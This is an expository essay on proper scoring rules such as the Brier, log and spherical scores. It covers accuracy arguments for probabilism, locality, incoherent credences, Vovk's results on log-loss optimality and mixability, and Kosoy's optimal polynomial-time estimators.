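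Later proofs are less fragile than this suggests. In 2009 Joel Predd and colleagues proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that dominates it under any continuous, strictly proper rule that adds up the scores of the individual propositions. That covers the Brier score, the log score applied to each proposition as a yes/no event, and infinitely many others. Norton's power rules fall outside the theorem because they are improper unless n = 2. Even the exponent 2.01 is acceptable if one adjusts the other half of the rule. By a formula in Norton's own paper, a loss of xⁿ when the event does not happen gives a proper rule if the loss when it happens is

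xⁿ − (n/(n − 1))·xⁿ⁻¹ + 1.

For n = 2 this is (1 − x)².

Norton replies that considering only strictly proper rules assumes what the argument is meant to prove. If someone's credences in exclusive outcomes add up to 1.2 and she weights the possible losses by those credences, she will expect a lower loss under every strictly proper rule if she divides them all by 1.2 before reporting them. Joyce defended the restriction in 2009 by arguing that any set of probabilities could be the known chances of some process, such as the throws of a loaded die. Someone who knew those chances ought to adopt them, so a measure of inaccuracy should not count some other credences as at least as good in every case. Norton answers that this requirement will seem harmless only to people who already favour probabilities. Robert Williams and Pettigrew start instead from Frank Ramsey's remark that if someone must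 have the same confidence that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, it is best for that confidence to equal the proportion that are. They turn this into a test on which, if two of three propositions are true, the most accurate single credence to have in all three must be 2/3. If scores must also be continuous and add up across propositions, the rules that pass are exactly the continuous strictly proper ones.

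The charge of circularity matters less to someone who already states probabilities and only wants to know how to grade them. It matters more to her that the proofs work for a whole family of rules, so they give no reason to prefer the Brier score to the others.

### Locality and the log score

The log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, a property called locality. When there are three or more possible outcomes, the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability. In an example of Douven's, Charlotte wins an election against two other candidates. David and Frank had both given her a probability of 0.4, but David had given the others 0.1 and 0.5, while Frank had given them 0.3 each. Both forecasters have a log score of 0.92. Their Brier losses, averaged over the candidates, are 0.21 for David and 0.18 for Frank.

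Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill proved in 1966 that the log score is the only smooth proper rule with this property. Suppose the loss is φ(x), where x is the probability given to the actual outcome. With true probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the expected loss of reporting x₁, x₂ and 1 − x₁ − x₂ is

p₁φ(x₁) + p₂φ(x₂) + p₃φ(1 − x₁ − x₂).

If honest reporting is optimal, the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are zero at the true probabilities, so p₁φ′(p₁) = p₃φ′(p₃) = p₂φ′(p₂). This holds for all probabilities only if xφ′(x) is constant, which makes φ a multiple of −ln x. McCutcheon shows that the result holds without assuming smoothness.

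The theorem does not apply to yes/no events considered one at a time, because with only two outcomes the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so every rule is local.

McCutcheon's main argument for locality concerns untested predictions. Someone tosses a coin, and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy thinks the die, if rolled, has a one-in-three chance of landing six, and Beatrice thinks it has an even chance. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier loss, summed over the three outcomes (heads, tails and a six, tails and no six), is 0.140, and Beatrice's is 0.135. Amy's loss is higher because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled.

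The log score of a joint prediction is also the sum of the scores of its steps, because P(A and B) = P(A)·P(B given A). A knockout tournament with 64 players has 2⁶³ possible sets of results, so nobody could state a probability for each. But a forecaster can give a probability for each of the 63 matches as it comes up, and her log scores for the matches add up to the log score of her implied forecast for the whole tournament.

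Total Brier scores can rank two forecasters differently depending on how one divides the question. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, another gives 1/3 and 4/5, both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both. Adding the squared errors for the two cities gives losses of 0.50 and 0.48, so the second forecaster does better. Adding them for the four possible combinations of weather gives losses of 0.75 and 0.84, so the first does better. Both methods are proper, so requiring a proper score does not determine which one to use.

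Two practical uses, betting and data compression, also lead to the log score. Suppose a bettor repeatedly divides all her money among the possible outcomes in proportion to her probabilities. If an outcome to which she gave probability f occurs at odds that return o dollars for every dollar staked, her wealth is multiplied by f·o, so its logarithm rises by ln o minus her log loss. Because everyone faces the same odds, the difference in log wealth growth between two such bettors equals the difference between their total log scores. The physicist J. L. Kelly showed in 1956 that a bettor who knows the true probabilities maximises the long-run growth of her wealth by betting this way. In data compression, an efficient code based on a forecast uses about −log₂ f bits to record an outcome with stated probability f. If an event happens half the time and the code assumes a probability of 1/4, it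 wastes about 0.21 bits per record. Learning theory also supports the log score, since under certain conditions a predictor that is best under it is also best under other proper rules.

McCutcheon reads the code length as a measure of ignorance. A forecaster who gave rain a probability of 1/4 gains two bits of information on learning that it rained, and someone who knows more beforehand has less left to learn. This account of inaccuracy is attractive, but arguments from betting or compression support the log score only for people whose gains and losses compound or whose losses are proportional to code length.

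### The price of one confident error

Selten objected that the log score's infinite penalty makes it an "unforgivable sin" to describe something extremely improbable as impossible. McCutcheon accepts this consequence, since someone who really had a credence of zero would bet any amount against the event. He also points out that the penalty is mild for anyone who avoids zero, since a forecaster who gives an event a one-in-a-trillion chance loses about 40 bits if it happens.

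Selten also thought the log score too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, because there is rarely a good reason to say 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰. McCutcheon replies that such errors hardly matter on average. If a coin has a probability of 10⁻⁵ of landing neither heads nor tails, a forecaster who says 10⁻¹⁰ has an excess log loss of about 0.0001 per toss, and one who says 10⁻⁵⁰ has about 0.001. But these are long-run averages, and if the rare outcome occurs once in a short record, the second forecaster's loss on that toss is 115, about the same as the total loss over 166 ordinary tosses for someone who gives heads and tails 0.5 each.

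A wrongly recorded outcome can have the same effect without any fault in the forecast. Suppose a hundred events each have a true probability of 0.0001, none of them happens, and a clerk enters one as having happened. A forecaster who correctly said 0.0001 every time has a total log loss of 9.2, and one who said 0.01 every time has 5.6. Their Brier losses are 0.9998 and 0.9900. The worse forecaster scores better under both rules, but the Brier gap is only about what a forecaster gains by saying 0.51 instead of 0.50 about one event that happens. Under the log score, the better forecaster would have to call more than five coin flips correctly with certainty, while the other said 0.50 for each, to make up the gap.

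If an event has probability p and a fraction ε of records are wrong, whether or not the event happened, then the record will show the event with probability p + ε(1 − 2p), which is the best report under every proper rule. When 1% of records are wrong, a forecaster should therefore never report less than 0.01. The log score penalizes her heavily if she ignores this, so in practice it partly measures how well she has allowed for clerical mistakes. Clipping reduces the problem, but the clipping limits come from facts about the records, not from the aim of accuracy.

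### Rules that depend on the purpose

The accuracy arguments leave a choice among proper rules, and Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, stops trying to choose on grounds of accuracy alone. He interprets the weight function in terms of a single agent who does not yet know which decisions she will face, rather than many decision makers. Her weight at each threshold is the probability density of her facing a decision at that threshold, multiplied by the stakes she expects if she does, so her scoring rule summarises the decisions she expects to face.

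No standard rule fits all of an agent's credences. The difference between a 0.01 and a 0.0001 chance that her house will burn down affects how much insurance she should buy, so near zero her rule should resemble the log score. But she would act the same way at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷, where the log score still distinguishes sharply. For rain, Levinstein thinks the spherical score fits better, because decisions about umbrellas and picnics mostly depend on whether rain is more likely than not. Questions can also differ in total weight. Whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd can carry very little, because hardly anyone will ever bet on it.

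The rule also affects which evidence she should prefer. Suppose she gives her team a 0.5 chance of having won. She can find out who pitched, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or she can make an enquiry that has a 20% chance of revealing the result and otherwise gives her no information. Finding out who pitched gives her the lower expected Brier loss (0.1875 against 0.2), but the enquiry gives her the lower expected log loss (0.55 against 0.56).

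Levinstein's account assumes that the agent is already coherent and maximises expected utility, so it cannot replace the arguments for probabilism. Someone who values accuracy for its own sake may also reject it. But approaches that seem purer can involve a similar hidden choice of weights. Pettigrew describes a proposal by Gabrielle Kerbel, building on work by Sophie Horowitz, that scores a credence c in X by the guesses it supports. The agent must guess either that X is true or that a coin with a known chance q of heads will land heads, and she gets a point if she is right. Averaged over all q from 0 to 1 with equal weight, her expected score is 1 − (1 − c)²/2 when X is true and 1/2 − c²/2 when it is false. In each case this is a constant minus half the Brier penalty, and it results from weighting every q equally.

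Douven argues from a case where the outcomes have a natural order, such as the grades A, B and C that a student might get. With the same probabilities as in the election, David gives these grades 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, Emma gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the student gets a C. David seems to have done better, because he put more probability on the grade next to the right one, but the Brier and log scores rank them equal. The ranked probability score, which the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed in 1969, averages the squared errors of the probabilities for "an A" and "a B or better". It gives David 0.185 and Emma 0.305, and it is strictly proper. This is a good reason to reject locality when outcomes have a natural order, though not in an election, where no losing candidate is closer to the winner than another.

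Douven goes further and defends some improper rules that weight errors by their distance from the truth. Under one of these, David minimises his expected penalty by changing his probabilities to 0.146, 0.548 and 0.306. If he keeps revising them this way, he ends at 0.083, 0.833 and 0.083, and so do colleagues who started with different opinions. Douven agrees that nobody should use such a rule to assess their own beliefs, but he thinks an employer could use one to grade applicants who don't know about it. Secrecy removes the incentive to misreport, but the ranking is still biased. If grades followed David's probabilities, an applicant who reported the distorted ones would score better on average than one who reported David's, so the employer would need some reason to prefer that applicant.

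### Agents who cannot be fully coherent

So far the forecaster's probabilities have been consistent with one another. But a person with opinions about hundreds of related claims on elections, prices and growth will almost certainly break the probability axioms somewhere, and finding every inconsistency may take more computation than she can do. She can learn from dominance arguments that some coherent set of credences would be better than hers, but not whether becoming slightly less incoherent would help.

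Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel gave a partial answer in 2017. They measure a person's incoherence by the smallest divergence, under the chosen scoring rule, between the person's credences and any coherent set. They prove that if the rule is continuous, strictly proper and convex, any step along the straight line toward the nearest coherent set reduces the person's incoherence and lowers their loss in every possible case. The Brier and log scores are convex in the required sense, but the spherical score is not.

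Suppose someone gives credence 0.8 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. Under the Brier score, the nearest coherent credences are 0.6 and 0.4, and the point halfway to them is 0.7 and 0.5.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Brier loss if it rains | Brier loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The full move lowers her loss by 0.08 in either case, and 0.08 is also her degree of incoherence. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* discusses a related result from Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, which is that some move of this kind also reduces the amount a bookmaker could be sure to win from her. Konek thinks Staffel's argument needs a small amendment.

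The guarantee covers only moves toward the nearest coherent set of credences. Credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.3 in no rain are incoherent, but if it rains, their Brier loss is 0.10, while the coherent credences 0.4 and 0.6 have a loss of 0.72.

The nearest coherent set of credences also depends on the scoring rule. If someone gives 0.99 to rain and 0.31 to no rain, the nearest coherent probability of rain is 0.84 under the Brier score and 0.94 under the log score, because a move away from 0.99 counts as a larger change under the log score. Which of two people is more incoherent can also depend on the rule. For example, one person gives 0.5 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, and another gives 0.0001 to a flood and 0.95 to no flood. Under the Brier score the first is four times as incoherent as the second (0.005 against 0.0012), but under the log score the second is more than four times as incoherent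 as the first (0.047 against 0.010). So someone with time to repair only one of these pairs of credences needs a scoring rule to decide which one to repair.

Learning raises a similar problem, even for coherent agents. In *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy*, Pettigrew examines a method that he and Leitgeb had proposed. When evidence rules out some possibilities, the agent sets their probabilities to zero and chooses the others to minimise her expected inaccuracy, as judged by her old probabilities. Suppose her old probabilities were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and she learns that the third possibility is false. The standard Bayesian rule, conditionalisation, keeps the ratio of the other two, giving 0.857 and 0.143. Under the Brier score, Pettigrew and Leitgeb's method splits the freed 0.3 equally, giving 0.75 and 0.25. Under the log score, every choice has infinite expected loss, because she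 now gives zero to a possibility that her old probabilities put at 0.3. If she instead gives it a small probability and lets that shrink to zero, the method agrees with conditionalisation.

The log score has the opposite weakness in this setting. It counts only the credence in the truth, so someone who is certain of every possibility at once gets a perfect score, and it therefore provides no argument for probabilism. Pettigrew looked for a rule that supports both norms and proved that there is essentially only one, which he calls the enhanced log score. Up to a constant, the loss for a credence x is x − ln x if the possibility is actual and x if it is not. For coherent credences, these losses add up to the ordinary log score plus a constant. The added x penalises anyone whose credences add up to more than 1.

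This is weaker evidence against the Brier score than it may seem, because the disagreement arises from counting losses in possibilities that the agent has already excluded. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that if she instead plans in advance how to respond to each piece of evidence, conditionalisation minimises her expected loss under every proper rule. Her plan for a given piece of evidence affects her loss only if she receives that evidence, and a proper rule then makes her conditional probabilities the report with the lowest expected loss.

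An incoherent agent cannot simply follow that plan because, as De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, conditionalisation is not defined for incoherent starting credences. They extend a betting argument for conditionalisation to derive a property that updating plans should have whether or not the agent starts out coherent. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic (2021) assumes that incoherent agents would use some form of Bayesian updating and finds that it can make them less coherent, depending on the data. Two people who start with the same incoherent credences and reason in the same way can then differ in coherence merely because they saw different evidence.

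## Is a predictor that is best under the log score also best under the others?

A perfect predictor is best under every proper scoring rule, but an imperfect one may be best under only one. In *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, Vovk (2015) argues that predictors that are best under the log score always do well under the other rules. He proves that, among algorithms that forecast forever, one that is optimal under the log score is also optimal under the Brier score, the spherical score and many others, but the converse is false.

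### A benchmark with unlimited time

In Vovk's setting, a prediction algorithm is a computer program. At each step it receives some inputs, such as today's barometer reading, and outputs a probability for an event, based on all the data it has received. It is then told whether the event happened. Its cumulative loss is the sum of its losses so far. Vovk assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise, so there is no true probability to compare the forecasts with.

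No program is best on every sequence, so the best program cannot serve as the substitute. Kalnishkan's *Predictive Complexity for Games with Finite Outcome Spaces* shows this for the Brier score. For any program, there is a sequence in which the event happens whenever the program's forecast is below about 3/8, and not otherwise. The program loses at least 1/16 at every step of this sequence. A second program that contains a copy of the first can compute each outcome in advance and lose nothing.

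Predictive complexity gets round this by admitting competitors that nobody could run in real time. A competitor needs only a program that computes upper bounds on its cumulative loss, and these bounds must fall toward the exact value. Nobody need ever know how close they have come. At each step, its loss must be at least that of some possible forecast, whichever outcome occurs. Number these competitors 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let kᵢ be the cumulative loss of number i. The benchmark is

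K = −(1/η)·ln( Σ 2^(−i)·e^(−η·kᵢ) ),

where η is a positive constant that depends on the scoring rule. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so K is at most kᵢ + i·(ln 2)/η. The benchmark therefore matches every competitor to within a constant that does not grow with the length of the sequence. Vovk describes it as the loss of an ideal strategy whose computation may take infinitely long.

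An algorithm is optimal for a sequence if its cumulative loss never exceeds K by more than some fixed amount. Under the log score, when past outcomes are the only inputs, this is the same as Martin-Löf's standard definition of a random sequence. The algorithm has found every pattern that a computable test could detect.

### Mixability

The formula for K blends all the competitors, and the blend is a fair benchmark only if its loss at each step is one that a real forecast could achieve. A rule with this property is called mixable. More exactly, it is η-mixable if, for any forecasts fᵢ with weights qᵢ that add up to 1, there is a single forecast f with

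e^(−η·L(y, f)) ≥ Σ qᵢ·e^(−η·L(y, fᵢ)) for both y = 0 and y = 1.

For the log score with η = 1, e^(−L) is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome, so the weighted average of the forecasts satisfies the condition exactly.

Mixability also has a practical meaning, explained in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2018). Suppose a learner sees the forecasts of N experts before making her own. If the rule is η-mixable, she can keep her cumulative loss at most (ln N)/η above the best expert's at every step, whatever happens. With ten experts, that bound is 2.3 under the log score and 1.15 under the Brier score, however many forecasts she makes. If the rule is not η-mixable, no strategy can guarantee the (ln N)/η bound.

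Under Vovk's criterion, a smooth proper rule is mixable if t(1 − t)·w(t), the ratio of its weight to the log score's at threshold t, is bounded above across all thresholds. The largest possible η is 1 divided by the least upper bound of that ratio.

| Rule | t(1 − t)·w(t) | Range | Largest η |
|---|---|---|---|
| log score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 2t(1 − t) | 0 to 0.5 | 2 |
| spherical score | t(1 − t)/(t² + (1 − t)²)^(3/2) | 0 to 0.71 | 1.41 |
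| boosting loss (times two) | 1/√(t(1 − t)) | 2 to infinity | none |

### Why optimality under the log score carries over

Vovk proved that an algorithm that is optimal for a sequence under the log score is also optimal for it under every computable, proper, mixable rule. His proof is geometric, but the idea is easy to express in algebra. Any algorithm that beats the original under one of these rules can be used to build one that beats the original under the log score.

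Suppose that at some step the algorithm says p and the rival says q. If the rule is proper and η-mixable, then

p·e^(η(L(1, p) − L(1, q))) + (1 − p)·e^(η(L(0, p) − L(0, q))) ≤ 1.

To prove the inequality, we blend the two forecasts, giving q a tiny weight δ. Let X be the exponential factor for the outcome that occurs. By mixability, there is a single forecast whose loss is about δ(X − 1)/η below the algorithm's, whichever outcome occurs. But if the event has probability p, properness implies that no forecast has a lower expected loss than p. So the average of X − 1 can't be positive, which is what the inequality states.

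Since the two terms add up to at most 1, there is a probability r such that r is at least the first term and 1 − r is at least the second. A new forecaster who says r has a log loss that is below the algorithm's by at least η times the rival's advantage, whatever happens. (If the rival does worse at this step, the new forecaster's log loss rises by at most η times the difference.)

For example, suppose the algorithm predicts 0.5 and the rival predicts 0.8 under the Brier score, where η is 2. The two terms are 0.761 and 0.229, so the new forecaster can predict 0.77. If the event happens, the rival's Brier loss is 0.21 lower than the algorithm's, and the new forecaster's log loss is 0.43 lower than the algorithm's. If it does not happen, the rival's Brier loss is 0.39 higher, and the new forecaster's log loss is just under 0.78 higher.

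These differences add up over the sequence, so a rival that is 100 ahead of the algorithm under the Brier score yields a forecaster at least 200 ahead of it under the log score. Vovk's proof applies the same step to the benchmark K instead of a single rival. An algorithm that stays within a fixed distance of the benchmark under the log score therefore stays within about half that distance, plus a constant, under the Brier score.

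### Where the converse fails

Suppose the event never happens, and an algorithm assigns it probability t^(−0.6) at each step t from the second on. A forecaster that always predicts 0 has zero loss on this sequence, so the benchmark stays bounded under both rules. The algorithm's Brier loss at step t is t^(−1.2), and these losses sum to about 4.6 over all steps. Its log loss at step t is about t^(−0.6), so its total log loss after T steps grows like 2.5·T^0.4.

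| Steps T | Forecast at step T | Total Brier loss | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.063 | 2.6 | 14.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 3.3 | 38.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 4.3 | 628 |

The algorithm is therefore optimal under both the Brier and spherical scores, but not under the log score. Vovk shows that an algorithm that is optimal under either the Brier or the spherical score can have a shortfall under the log score that grows almost as fast as √T.

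In the crowd of decision makers, those with low thresholds lose the most. Someone who takes precautions whenever the probability is above one half does so needlessly twice. Someone whose threshold is 0.001 does so about 100,000 times, with a rescaled loss of 0.001 each time, for a total of about 100. The Brier score gives people with very low thresholds so little weight that their weighted losses have a finite total.

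The algorithm's forecasts are still good on average, with a mean log loss of 0.0006 over a million steps. Optimality in Vovk's sense is a much stricter standard than a good average score because it concerns the total loss.

The log score is also the most demanding rule only among mixable ones. Suppose the event never happens and the algorithm assigns it probability t^(−1.5) at each step t from the second on. The total log loss never exceeds 1.8, so the algorithm is optimal under the log score. Its total boosting loss, on the scale of the table above, is about 245 after a million steps and grows without limit. By Vovk's reasoning, a user should then prefer the boosting loss, since it is more selective than the log score on this sequence. He excludes such rules because predictive complexity doesn't exist for them. That is a good mathematical reason, but it doesn't show that their extra weight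 on extreme probabilities is misplaced.

### What clipping changes

Vovk proves that if all forecasts are clipped to lie between ε and 1 − ε, an algorithm that is optimal under one smooth, computable, proper, mixable rule is optimal under all such rules.

An algorithm's shortfall against the benchmark can still differ between two rules by a constant factor. Vovk expresses this factor through the curvature of the losses, and *The Geometry of Mixability* (Cabrera Pacheco and Williamson, 2023) shows that the ratio of two rules' curvatures is the inverse ratio of their weight functions. The factor is therefore the largest ratio between the weights in the permitted range. The log score's weight is twice the Brier score's at a threshold of one half, about 50 times as large at 0.01, and about 500 times as large at 0.001. If predictions are clipped at 0.001, an algorithm that trails the benchmark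 by 1 under the Brier score could trail it by about 500 under the log score, apart from an additive constant.

In the example above, the clipped algorithm reaches 0.001 after 100,000 steps and stays there, as does the best competitor under the same limits. By then it is behind that competitor by 4 under the Brier score and by 150 under the log score. Neither gap grows after that, so the algorithm counts as optimal under both rules, but a user scoring 100,000 forecasts would still see a large difference.

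### A guarantee for finite errors

In *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, Painsky and Wornell (2018) prove a bound that applies to a single forecast. Under any smooth, strictly proper rule that is convex in the report, the forecast's excess loss is at most C times its excess log loss, where C can be any constant greater than w(1/2)/2.

This follows from the rule's weight function w(t). Excess loss is the integral of |p − t|·w(t) between the truth p and the report, so if a rule's weight is never more than C times the log score's, its excess loss is never more than C times the excess log loss. Convexity limits how steeply the weight can rise toward 0 and 1, because it implies that t·w(t) never falls as t increases. Below one half, w(t) is therefore at most w(1/2)/(2t), and a symmetric argument bounds it above one half. No constant C works for the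 boosting loss, which is also not mixable.

For the Brier score, comparing the weights directly gives a better constant. The log score's weight, 1/(t(1 − t)), is never less than 4, and the Brier score's is always 2. It follows that

excess log loss ≥ 2(f − p)².

For a yes/no event, Pinsker's inequality uses the excess log loss to bound the distance between the forecast and the true probability. If the excess log loss is 0.02, the forecast is within 0.1 of the true probability. Beretta, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *Generalized Pinsker Inequality for Bregman Divergences of Negative Tsallis Entropies*, describe the inequality as the standard way to get such a bound. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) gives a slightly sharper bound, but the two are practically the same for small errors.

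The log score has a further advantage when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Her excess log loss is 0.144, and her excess Brier loss, summed over the outcomes, is 0.125. If a thousand outcomes are equally likely and she gives half of them 0.0015 each and the other half 0.0005 each, a quarter of the probability is still in the wrong place and her excess log loss is still 0.144, but her excess Brier loss is only 0.00025. Beretta and colleagues prove that the constant in Pinsker's inequality is the same for any number of outcomes under the log score, but shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of outcomes under the Brier score. A small excess Brier loss therefore guarantees much less about how close the forecast is to the true probabilities when there are a thousand outcomes than when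 there are two.

The guarantee works in only one direction. Painsky and Wornell point out that growing a decision tree with the log criterion also bounds its Brier criterion, but growing it with the Brier criterion gives no such bound on the log criterion. The bound also doesn't settle which of two predictors is better under the Brier score. Of the two earlier forecasters, A did better under the Brier score and B did better under the log score. B's mean excess log loss of 0.010 guarantees an excess Brier loss of at most 0.005, and its actual excess Brier loss is almost exactly that. A's mean excess log loss of 0.043 guarantees only that its excess Brier loss is at most 0.022, but the actual figure is 0.0002.

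For a weak predictor, the bound gives almost no information. A predictor that says 0.5 on every question has an excess Brier loss of at most 0.25. Pinsker's inequality guarantees nothing better than that once a predictor's excess log loss reaches 0.5, and once that loss reaches 2, the inequality allows any excess Brier loss. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality is useful for large losses, but *On f-Divergences* (2018) finds that it becomes tighter than Pinsker's only when the excess log loss passes 1.594, where both allow an excess Brier loss of 0.80.

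Painsky and Wornell's own data show how loose the guarantee can be. They scored 33,134 rain forecasts from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, made over three days in April 2016, when it rained in 9% of cases. The Bureau had sometimes forecast a zero chance of rain when it did rain, so its log loss was infinite. Painsky and Wornell then passed the forecasts through a logistic regression fitted to January's data under the log score.

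| Forecasts | Brier loss | Log loss | Wrong yes/no calls at a threshold of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0676 | infinite | 8.98% |
| Revised | 0.0675 | 0.234 | 9.01% |

The revision removed the infinite log loss and made the other scores almost no worse, which is a good practical reason to attend to the log score. But the theorem does little to explain the good Brier result. A log loss of 0.234 implies only that the excess Brier loss is at most 0.117, which is more than the entire Brier loss of 0.0675. The original forecasts had practically the same Brier loss, and the theorem gives no bound for them because their log loss was infinite.

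### Should everyone use the log score?

Vovk recommends the log score for evaluating prediction algorithms because it is the most selective of the three standard rules. He acknowledges the common complaint that even the best algorithms often have an infinite average log loss on large test sets. Clipping the predictions prevents infinite losses, but by his corollary it also makes the three rules equally selective in the sense his theorem uses.

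A more serious difficulty is that optimality in this sense doesn't depend on any finite stretch of the sequence. An algorithm that assigns 0.5 for its first billion steps and forecasts perfectly afterwards is optimal under every rule discussed here. The benchmark's constant can also be large. Under the log score, K is guaranteed to match competitor number 1,000 only to within 693, which is more than the total log loss of the algorithm in the table after a million steps. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine which of two algorithms will do better over the next year.

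The result also holds when the benchmark has limited computing time, because the new forecaster in the proof only has to run the algorithm and the rival and combine their two forecasts with a short formula. The benchmark can be any class of programs that contains all such combinations, such as those whose running time grows no faster than some power of the length of the sequence (polynomial time). If no program in the class is ever more than b ahead of the algorithm under the log score, none is ever more than b/2 ahead under the Brier score, even when the sequence is finite.

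Work on average losses also suggests that a time limit alone doesn't change how the rules are related. In *Generalised Entropies and Asymptotic Complexities of Languages*, Kalnishkan, Vyugin and Vovk study the lowest average loss that any strategy can achieve in the long run on a given set of sequences. If that loss is 0.347 under the log score, their theorem implies that it is between 0.098 and 0.125 under the Brier score. It is 0.098 when each event has an 11% chance and can't be predicted any better than that, and 0.125 when half the outcomes are coin flips and the rest are certain. The range is the same if strategies must run in polynomial time.

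A learner who can blend forecasts freely may not have to choose between the rules. Chernov and Vovk describe a method that competes with every expert under both the log and Brier scores at once. With ten experts, the most by which the learner's loss can exceed any expert's rises from 2.3 to 3.0 under the log score and from 1.15 to 1.5 under the Brier score.

A class of predictors that lacks the necessary combinations undermines the recommendation. The forecaster who believes 5% but can answer only 1% or 10% should say 10% under the log score and 1% under the Brier score. Combining these two answers by the formula in the proof would give an answer between 7.2% and 8.2%, which would beat 10% under the log score, but she isn't allowed to give it.

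## What is the best probability for a question one lacks the time to compute?

In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) imagines two friends out walking when a car passes with the licence plate 7614829. One bets that the number is composite and offers the other odds of 10 to 1. Neither can factorise a seven-digit number in their head, but the other should accept if the chance that the number is prime is above 1 in 11.

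By the prime number theorem, about one number in ln n is prime near n. Here ln n is 15.8, which gives a chance of about 6%. She can also see that the number is odd, that its digits add up to 37, so 3 does not divide it, and that it doesn't end in 0 or 5. Half of all numbers are even and almost none of those are prime, so an odd number is prime twice as often as an arbitrary number of the same size. Ruling out 3 and 5 raises the chance by further factors of 3/2 and 5/4:

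0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 22%.

(Without rounding the first factor, the answer is nearly 24%.) She accepts the bet and loses, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

Her estimate was still sensible for the time she had. Trying 7, 11 and 13 as well would have raised it to about 33%. Trying every prime below 271 would have raised it to about 63%, and then dividing by 271 would have lowered it to 0. The best probability therefore depends on the time available, and a little more time can move it further from the truth.

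### What ordinary probability leaves out

As with the billionth digit of π, the true probability is 0 or 1, because the number on the plate already determines the answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows that the probability axioms rule out anything in between. The axioms require a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. A perfectly coherent reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

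A bounded reasoner needs some other standard by which 22% is a good answer and 90% a bad one. Kosoy starts with a case where information is limited. Suppose someone picks a number at random and tells the reasoner only its approximate size and whether 2, 3 or 5 divides it. The best probability that the number is prime is the proportion of primes among numbers with the same clues. This is also the answer given by the rule with the lowest expected squared error among all rules that depend only on the clues. This second definition doesn't use conditional probability, so it still makes sense when time is limited, if we replace "rules that depend only on the clues" with "rules that a fast algorithm can compute".

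### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Let the questions come in sizes k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, such as numbers with k digits, and let each size have a probability distribution over its questions. Write y(x) for the right answer to question x, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of k. An efficient algorithm f is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every efficient algorithm g,

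E[(f(x) − y(x))²] ≤ E[(g(x) − y(x))²] + ε(k),

where ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other such power. The error term ε may depend on g.

The distribution matters because the best fast answer depends on which questions tend to come up. Someone who reads numbers off licence plates should give 7614829 a lower probability of being prime than someone who reads them in a book about primes. The definition needs an error term because an algorithm can store the answers to any finite set of questions, so no single algorithm could be best at every size.

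The licence plate example does not strictly fit this definition. Algorithms can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator would eventually give every number a probability of being prime close to 0 or 1. Kosoy suggests that a tighter limit on computation would cover the example, but does not develop one.

Some of Kosoy's algorithms also receive an advice string, which may depend on the size k but not on the particular question. The advice is like the result of a long calculation done in advance. It makes more estimators possible, but it also improves the estimators they are compared against, so optimality becomes harder to achieve.

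A standard construction from cryptography gives a question for which the best efficient answer is always 1/2. A one-way function h is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can recover its input with more than negligible probability. (Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though much of cryptography relies on them.) Suppose h never gives the same output for two inputs. Someone picks two random strings of k bits, a and b, and announces h(a) and b. The question is whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd. The announcement determines the answer, since only one string a produces h(a). But Goldreich and Levin proved that if h is one-way, no efficient algorithm can guess this "hard-core bit" correctly with probability more than negligibly above one half.

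Always answering 1/2 gives an expected squared error of 0.25. Suppose some efficient g achieved 0.24. We could then build a guesser that answers yes with probability g(x) and no otherwise. It would be wrong with a probability equal to the average of |g − y|, which is at most √0.24, or about 0.49. It would therefore be right at least 51% of the time, which contradicts the theorem. For the same reason, 1/2 is also the best efficient answer under the log score. The guesser is right with a probability equal to the average of e^(−log loss), so if g had an average log loss of 0.68, instead of the 0.693 from always answering 1/2, the guesser would be right more than 50.6% of the time.

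### Errors that no fast test can detect

If an estimator is optimal, its errors can't contain a pattern that an efficient algorithm could find, because a rival could find the pattern and correct for it. To make this exact, let s(x) be any efficiently computable test with values between −1 and 1, and let the rival be f − t·s for some small number t. Since f is optimal,

E[(f − y)²] ≤ E[(f − t·s − y)²] + ε.

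Expanding the square on the right and rearranging gives

2t·E[(f − y)·s] ≤ t²·E[s²] + ε ≤ t² + ε.

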